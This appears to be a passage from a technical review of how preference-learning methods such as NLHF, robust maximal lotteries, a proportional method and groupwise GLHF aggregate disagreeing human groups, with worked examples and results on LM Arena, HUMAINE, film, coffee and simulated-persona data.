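### Group differences in two public datasets

Khalaf and colleagues looked for such differences in LM Arena votes from April to July 2025. The website shows each user two randomly chosen models' answers to the user's own prompt, so the mix of voters should be about the same for every pair of models. The researchers kept 23 models and the four most common prompt languages, which left 37,109 votes. English accounts for 71% of them, Polish 13%, Russian 10% and Chinese 7% (own arithmetic).

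The maximal lottery for the pooled votes puts all its weight on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To measure what pooling might hide, the researchers calculated a reversal rate for each pair of models, which is the chance that two languages, drawn in proportion to their vote counts, have opposite majorities. The five most disputed pairs have rates of 42% to 47%.

These rates are less striking than they look because they do not depend on how large each language's majority is. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, most English voters favoured Opus and most voters in every other language favoured Gemini. English supplied 54 of the 86 votes, so the rate is 2 × (54/86) × (32/86), or 47%. The rate cannot exceed 50% when the languages split into two sides (own arithmetic).

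Some of the majorities also rest on very few votes. In this pair, the Chinese majority comes from five votes and the Russian one from ten. If two models were equally popular in every language, the majorities in the three smaller languages would all differ from the English majority about one time in eight, ignoring ties (own arithmetic). The five highest rates among 253 pairs are therefore weak evidence about how often groups really disagree.

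The other main dataset, HUMAINE, records annotators' age, country, ethnic group and political affiliation. Khalaf and colleagues used 15 of its 33 models and mainly compared ethnic groups, the largest of which supplied 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392. HUMAINE is closer to the problem in preference training, because a preference model usually isn't given an annotator's ethnicity or politics. It is given the prompt, so NLHF could already respond differently to Polish and English prompts.

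Prompt language also mixes differences between people with differences in circumstances. A Polish speaker might write programming questions in English and personal ones in Polish. If the favoured model changes with the language, this may be because Polish speakers have different tastes, because they ask about different things, or because some models write better Polish.

### Robust lotteries

Khalaf and colleagues propose a lottery that does not rely on one estimate of the groups' shares. Let M⁽ᵏ⁾ be the margin table for group k. For any set of group weights w, the pooled table is

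M(w) = Σ_k w_k M⁽ᵏ⁾.

The developer starts from some reference weights and allows up to a fraction ρ of the total weight to move between groups. The robust lottery p maximises the worst margin it can get:

max over p of min over w and q of pᵀM(w)q.

The opponent therefore chooses both a rival lottery q and the group weights. With ρ = 0, the solution is the ordinary maximal lottery. With ρ = 1, the opponent can put all the weight on any one group, so the solution is the lottery whose performance in its worst group is highest.

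A computer can solve this problem as a linear program, in which the goal and constraints are all linear. The variables are a probability for each model and a number t. The program maximises t while keeping the lottery's margin against every rival at or above t under the least favourable weights. When ρ is small enough, those weights shift a fraction ρ of the total weight from the group where the lottery does best against that rival to the group where it does worst. The worst margin is then the average margin minus ρ times the gap between those two groups. The program's size grows in proportion to the number of models times the number of groups, and a developer can add other linear limits, such as a budget for running the models.

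In the English and Spanish example, full robustness produces a lottery that picks model 1 with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3, and never picks model 3. Its worst win rate in either language is 40%, compared with 20% if everyone gets model 1 (own arithmetic). Oddly, the lottery uses model 2, because it does well against model 3 among Spanish speakers, even though both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 by 80% to 20%. As a result, always answering with model 1 would beat the lottery by 60% to 40% in both languages.

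Partial robustness does not remove the jump either. With ρ = 0.1, the lottery gives the three models probabilities of 91%, 9% and 0% when the English share is 50%, but 43%, 4% and 53% when it is 45%, and most of the change happens abruptly near 49% (own arithmetic). The lottery can jump even though the win rate it guarantees varies smoothly with the shares. The solution stops depending on the shares only at ρ = 1.

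Khalaf and colleagues tested robust lotteries on a fifth of the votes, held out from the fit. In both datasets, raising ρ improved the win rate in the worst-off groups and modestly lowered it in the groups that had done best. On LM Arena, the fully robust lottery spread its weight over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. Its win rates on training and held-out votes differed by about 2 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the pooled lottery, so the robust result depended less on chance features of the sample.

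The held-out votes are better evidence than the reversal rates do provide that groups differ enough to matter. But the Chinese table has only about ten votes per pair of models (own arithmetic), so a method that concentrates on the worst-off group can easily concentrate on the noisiest one instead. The researchers give a formula for choosing ρ to cover sampling error in the groups' shares. For four languages and 37,109 votes, it gives about 0.025 at 95% confidence (own arithmetic). A much larger ρ therefore mainly reflects a decision about whom to protect, rather than uncertainty about the shares.

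The robust lottery gives up the ordinary Condorcet guarantee, but it still always selects a model if that model wins or ties every comparison under all the permitted weights and strictly beats each rival under at least some of them. At ρ = 1, this condition requires the model to win or tie every comparison in every group and beat each rival in at least one group.

The robust rule also loses population consistency. Khalaf and colleagues construct two populations in which an even mixture of two models is a robust choice, with a worst-case win rate of 25% in each. When the populations are combined, a mixture of one third and two thirds guarantees 33%, while the even mixture still guarantees at most 25%. This can happen because the least favourable table for a mixture may change when populations merge. The best guaranteed win rate in the combined population is at least the weighted average of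 the two original guarantees.

The study selects among finished models rather than training one. A developer could apply the same idea to NLHF by fitting a preference model for each group and letting the opponent choose both the group weights and the response. This would require a group label for each training comparison but no information about the user who receives the answer.

### When a 51% majority takes everything

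Suppose a preference model counts votes perfectly and 51% of people prefer y₁ to y₂. Unpenalised NLHF always returns y₁. Pooling has hidden nothing here, so better data would not change the result, and anyone who objects to it is objecting to majority rule.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes giving each response a probability closer to the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise probabilities do not reveal these shares, but they do limit them. Everyone who ranks y first prefers it to every rival, so the share who do so cannot exceed y's lowest win rate,

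u(y) = min over y′ ≠ y of P(y ≻ y′).

The method sets each response's probability to u(y) divided by the sum of u over all responses. With two responses, the sum is one, so the policy matches the shares, giving 51% and 49% in the example above. In the five-person colour example, u is 0.6 for blue, 0.4 for red and 0 for green, so the policy again matches the colours' shares of first choices (own arithmetic).

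The match can be much worse with more responses. In the inflation example, the plain paragraph, D, is nobody's favourite. If the three rankings belong to equally large groups of people, D's lowest win rate is 2/3, compared with 1/3 for each of A, B and C. The method then returns D 40% of the time and the others 20% each, so each group's favourite gets only 60% of its proportional share (own arithmetic).

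The strength of proportionality, α, is the smallest ratio of a response's probability to its share of first choices. The method guarantees that α is at least one divided by the sum of u. No method that uses only P can guarantee more than 2/M when there are M responses. Suppose every comparison is tied. Some response must get a probability of at most 1/M, but half the people might share a ranking that puts it first while the other half hold the exact reverse. Its share of first choices would then be one half, so α would be at most 2/M (own derivation).

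The paper compares the methods on four properties. NLHF, RLHF and the new method all satisfy Pareto efficiency, which concerns responses that everyone prefers. Monotonicity means that a response never loses probability when people move it up in their rankings. Maximal lotteries lack this property. Suppose red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by 60% to 40%, and another 10% of people then move red from just below blue to just above it. Red's probability falls from 33% to 25% under unpenalised NLHF but rises from 33% to 36% under the new method (own arithmetic).

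The other two properties are proportionality and a limit on manipulation. Under the second, a group that makes up a share w of the population can raise its favourite's probability to at most (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences. NLHF and RLHF offer no comparable guarantee for either. Picking a random person and returning their favourite satisfies all four properties, but a developer cannot do that from P alone.

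Proportionality conflicts with Condorcet consistency, because proportionality requires some probability for every response that anyone ranks first, and Condorcet consistency requires zero for all but the winner. A Condorcet winner's lowest win rate is above one half, and every other response's is below one half because it loses to the winner. The new method therefore guarantees only that the winner is the most likely response, and with many close rivals its probability can be barely above 1/M (own derivation).

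A parameter β lets the developer move back towards majority rule by making each probability proportional to u(y) · exp(βu(y)). In the limit of infinite β, the policy always returns the response with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner when one exists. For a vote of 60% to 40%, the winner gets 99% of the probability when β is about 21. Reaching the same share with a vote of 51% to 49% requires a β of about 230 (own arithmetic).

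The researchers tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, then used it to train a language model with 3 billion parameters. They could compute the people's true shares from the film data, and used simulated evaluators to supply the preferences in the other tests. Win rates are measured against a policy that picks films at random or against the language model before training.

| Test | Method | Win rate | Proportionality, α |
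|---|---|---|---|
| Films | RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| Films | NLHF | 0.771 | 0 |
| Films | Proportional method, β = 0 | 0.599 | 0.487 |
| Favourite colours | DPO | 0.857 | 0.000 |
| Favourite colours | Proportional method, β = 0 | 0.616 | 0.088 |
| Level of expertise | DPO | 0.770 | 0.132 |
| Level of expertise | Proportional method, β = 0 | 0.761 | 0.143 |
| Writing style | DPO | 0.848 | 0.379 |
| Writing style | Proportional method, β = 0 | 0.840 | 0.501 |

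The film results show the expected trade-off. The Borda rule maximises the average win rate against random films, so this metric favours RLHF over NLHF. It does not measure how well a method finds Condorcet winners.

The language-model results are weaker evidence. In the colour test, the group that fared worst got less than 9% of its proportional share even with β = 0. The gain for expertise was tiny. In the expertise and style tests, GPT-4.1 both supplied the comparisons and classified the trained model's answers, so classification errors may have obscured the effect. None of the tests included an NLHF policy. The researchers describe their findings as initial evidence that the method can scale.

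### Offering several responses

A language model can also show a user several responses and let them choose. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* measures how often a randomly chosen user likes at least one of k responses as much as a rival's single response. With the right policy, this happens at least k/(k + 1) of the time whatever the rival does, and no method can guarantee more in general. The guarantee is 67% for two responses and 80% for four.

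Sampling an NLHF policy several times does not achieve this. If 51% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, unpenalised NLHF returns y₁ every time, so even a hundred samples would not include y₂, which the other 49% prefer.

The paper instead changes the game to one with k + 1 players, who each submit one response. A player wins if a random user strictly prefers their response to all the others. If everyone uses the same policy, each player wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. At an equilibrium, no player can improve on this by switching to another response, so any rival response beats k samples from the equilibrium policy at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. This proves the guarantee. When k is 1, the game is ordinary NLHF.

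For the 51% to 49% vote, each response in the two-response equilibrium is y₁ with probability 0.505 and y₂ with probability 0.495. Users like at least one of the two responses as much as any fixed rival 87.5% of the time (own arithmetic), well above the guaranteed 67%, even though the two responses are identical about half the time.

The method does not preserve Condorcet consistency for individual responses when k, the number of responses, is greater than 1. In the three-group version of the inflation example, D is the Condorcet winner and NLHF always returns it. In the symmetric equilibrium, each response is D with probability 0.30 when k = 2 and 0.22 when k = 3. The probability tends to zero as k grows further (own arithmetic). This happens because D is a compromise, which is less useful when users are likely to see their own favourite among the responses.

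If the developer trains a policy for k responses but shows only one, the guaranteed win rate is 1/(k + 1). With k = 2, this is 33%, compared with 50% for NLHF. The developer therefore has to decide before training how many responses users will see.

The method does not require group labels, but it needs more than pairwise probabilities. With k = 2, the developer needs to know how often people prefer one response to both of two others, and populations with the same P can differ on this. Anonymous three-way choices would supply this information.

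Letting users choose between responses can also help when the prompt leaves out relevant circumstances. Someone revising for an exam can pick the technical definition of inflation without telling the model about the exam. But users have to read the extra responses, and an automatic selector may choose badly. The paper has no experiments with language models, so it does not measure either problem.

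### Giving different groups different policies

The methods so far give everyone the same policy. A developer who knows something about each user can do better by adapting the policy to the groups that user belongs to.

If the groups do not overlap, the developer can solve a separate NLHF game for each. Overlapping groups are harder to handle, since a user may be both a clinician and a parent but can receive only one answer. Solving a game for every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K games, many of them with very little data.

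Brodkey and colleagues avoid this with Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). It keeps one lottery for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for the groups they belong to. After a user compares two responses, GLHF updates the lotteries and weights for that user's groups. A group's weight rises when its lottery appears to do better than the current mixture. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds of training.

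With enough data, no single response or fixed lottery beats the final policy by a meaningful margin, on average, within any chosen group. Each group therefore gets the same bound on lost utility that Gölz and colleagues prove for the whole population. The bound is tighter when a group's members agree, and the loss tends to zero if they share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to return every time.

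The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but each group must supply enough of them. One comparison per person is enough if the developer knows that person's groups. The developer must also know the groups of each user who later receives an answer, which robust lotteries and the proportional method do not require.

The table applies the methods to the earlier example of five clinicians and five patients, assuming no penalties and unlimited data. Of the ten people, 30% rank the technical answer first, 40% the plain one and 30% the brief one. The probabilities were calculated for this report.

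| Method | Group information needed | Technical, plain, brief | Condorcet property |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF | None | 0%, 100%, 0% | Returns the pooled winner |
| Robust lottery, ρ = 1 | Group of each annotator | 20%, 60%, 20% | Returns a response that wins in every group |
| Proportional method, β = 0 | None | 23%, 54%, 23% | Makes the pooled winner the most likely response |
| Two responses, user chooses | None, but needs choices among three | 28%, 44%, 28% for each sample | None for a single response |
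| GLHF with separate groups | Group of each annotator and user | Technical for clinicians, brief for patients | Returns each group's own winner |

The GLHF policy beats the plain answer 60% to 40% within each group, and therefore overall, even though the plain answer is the pooled Condorcet winner. As in the inflation example, a policy that adapts to information missing from P can beat a response that no fixed policy can beat.

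When groups overlap, GLHF may have to compromise between them. Its guarantee then applies only to the average over each group's members, so some members may not get the group's Condorcet winner.

### Learning with and without group labels

Brodkey and colleagues tested whether group information helps by running GLHF with several overlapping groups and again with everyone in a single group, keeping the learning procedure otherwise the same. They also compared GLHF with NLHF and with an untrained policy that chose every option equally often.

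One study used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The researchers treated the ratings as utilities and generated one comparison for each person in the training set. The groups were the whole population and five overlapping groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The other study used six prewritten answers to a child's question about the colour of the sky. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each answer while playing 16 different personas, and the researchers combined these scores into 1,497 simulated respondents.

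The table shows the distortion in the group that fared worst, averaged over repeated tests on held-out ratings. A value of 1 means the policy did as well as the best fixed lottery for that group, and higher values are worse.

| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with several groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with a single group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained policy | 1.12 | 1.74 |

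In the coffee study, the worst-off group got roughly 93% of the best achievable utility with group labels and 80% without them (own arithmetic). Learning from pooled comparisons left that group worse off than no learning, because it raised average utility but lowered it in several groups. The untrained policy did badly on the answers partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

In these main tests, simulated people always chose the option they had rated higher, a case where the theorem gives no finite guarantee about utility. The advantage persisted when the researchers made the choices noisy. It also persisted when all the methods learned from the same comparisons, so it did not depend on GLHF choosing informative pairs.

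The measured results are much better than the theory alone suggests. For about 3,000 coffee drinkers, the formal bound at 95% confidence would allow a rival lottery to win 92% of comparisons against the learned policy, even in the whole population (own arithmetic). The researchers had seen the coffee data before choosing the groups, and they picked some because those groups' preferences differed from the average, so the gains may be smaller for groups chosen without looking at preferences.

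The experiment does not test how well either version finds a Condorcet winner. The researchers kept every lottery close to the untrained policy, so no coffee could have a probability above about 73% (own arithmetic). They worked with small, fixed sets of options instead of training a language model. With a language model, group labels would also have to help the preference model generalise to new prompts and responses, which these studies did not require.
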